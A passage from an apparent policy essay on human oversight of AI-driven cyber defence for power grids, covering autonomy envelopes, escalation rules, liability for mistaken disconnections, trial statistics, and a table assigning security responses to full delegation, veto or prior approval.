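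1. **Bounded autonomy.** The operator writes an "autonomy envelope" that lists permitted actions, equipment the software may never alter, time limits, and what happens if its sensors fail. An action ends when its time runs out unless a person renews it.
2. **Escalation thresholds.** The software calls a person, or restricts itself to milder actions, when a case passes a set limit.
3. **Auditability.** Protected logs connect each event to the data, the assessment and the action, and record which version of the model and the rules was running. Outsiders can check them.
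4. **Coordination across borders.** Operators warn neighbours whose systems an automatic action may affect, and agree on common terms and channels in advance.

The escalation rule has four conditions:

escalate if time > T, or confidence < C*, or risk > R, or effect on others > X

The operator sets the limits T, C*, R and X (C* is unrelated to the cost C in the threshold rule). Suppose software is 97% confident that an intruder controls a substation, and isolating the substation would leave dispatchers without readings for 20,000 customers. The confidence is high enough, but the risk probably exceeds R, so a person decides.

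In practice, both this proposal and CISA's advice would leave the most dangerous actions to people. They differ mainly over network actions such as isolating part of a control network, which Yazdinejad and colleagues would allow software to take within its envelope.

That is also the proposal's weakest point. Its sample list of permitted actions includes isolating a subnet (a small section of a network) but excludes touching protection relays. Isolating a subnet can still cut off data, and at the Hatch nuclear plant missing data alone caused a reactor to shut down. An envelope that lists only types of action is therefore not enough.

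The escalation rule also depends on the software's estimate of its own confidence. An intruder who fakes an attack convincingly can raise that estimate, and an unfamiliar attack may lower it when time is short. If the operator sets the limits too cautiously, the software will send people so many requests that approval becomes a formality again. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring false and missed escalations, which would help, but they illustrate the principles with an invented scenario and have not tested them on a grid.

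### Who answers for a wrong disconnection

If software disconnects a substation by mistake, there may be no person who made the decision at the time. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe responsibility as spread across designers, operators, vendors and owners. Stewart and colleagues find it unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator would be liable. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that customers "want accountability" after a ransomware attack that an AI mistake let through.

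Investigators might learn from good logs that version 4.2 of the software isolated the substation at 03:12 because of a faulty detection rule, but not who should compensate the factory that lost power. The company can settle some of the responsibility beforehand by having a named manager sign the limits for each action, which is in line with NIS2's requirement that management approve security measures. It can also agree with the vendor on who pays for damage caused by a faulty update, but vendors often cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid, which would cover little of the losses from a regional outage.

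Requiring human approval does not necessarily assign responsibility more fairly. A dispatcher with 30 seconds to approve an unfamiliar request may take the blame for a decision that the software effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the company did not give the dispatcher the time or information to refuse, whoever designed the procedure should be held responsible.

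### Which actions to delegate

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. That is a sensible default, but it is too broad. Closing a remote session and shutting down a power station are both security-critical, but only the first is easy to reverse. *Risks and Controls* proposes automating low-risk, reversible actions and leaving irreversible, novel or far-reaching ones to people. Stewart and colleagues likewise want a person to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker.

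A company can start by requiring human approval and delegate more as evidence accumulates. Stewart and colleagues suggest running the AI alongside human decision-makers for some months without letting it act, then automating specific functions once it meets a clear standard, such as being right 99% of the time. That standard is too easy to meet when attacks are rare, because software that never recommends anything would be right 100% of the time at a plant that nobody attacks during the trial.

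The number of needless disconnections the software would have caused is a better measure. If a trial of n months has none, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per month. Six months without one at a single site therefore rule out only rates above one every two months. The same trial at 40 similar sites gives 240 site-months and rules out rates above about one per site every seven years, provided the sites' errors are independent. The company also needs to replay recorded or simulated attacks to find out what the software would miss.

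In the table, full delegation means the software acts and staff review the record later. With a veto, the software acts and immediately alerts a person who can reverse the action. The table's assignments are starting points for a company that has tested its software and knows which equipment depends on which data.

| Response | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Full delegation, with a limit on volume | There is nothing to undo, but too many alerts wear out the people who read them |
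| Kill a program | Full delegation if it is destroying decoy files; otherwise a veto in offices and prior approval on control-room computers | A wiper leaves no time to ask, and few harmless programs touch decoys; weaker evidence does not justify risking an operator's display |
| Block a remote session | Veto | Staff can reopen a session in minutes, while an intruder may use the same minutes to spread; someone must be reachable in case a supplier is in the middle of a repair |
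| Disable an account | Veto for one person's account; prior approval for shared and machine accounts | One person can wait for a new login, but a whole shift or a control system may depend on a shared one |
| Isolate a network segment | Veto in offices; prior approval in control networks, except where tests show that the equipment runs safely without its links | Office staff lose some work, but in a plant the loss of data may stop the process before anyone can object |
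| Disconnect a site | Prior approval, with a limit across all sites | Reconnection takes hours, and one faulty rule could disconnect many sites at once |
| Trip a generator | Prior approval when the only evidence is a cyber alarm; protection relays and safety systems continue to act alone | A veto comes too late to prevent the shutdown, whereas relays and safety systems respond to physical danger that cannot wait |
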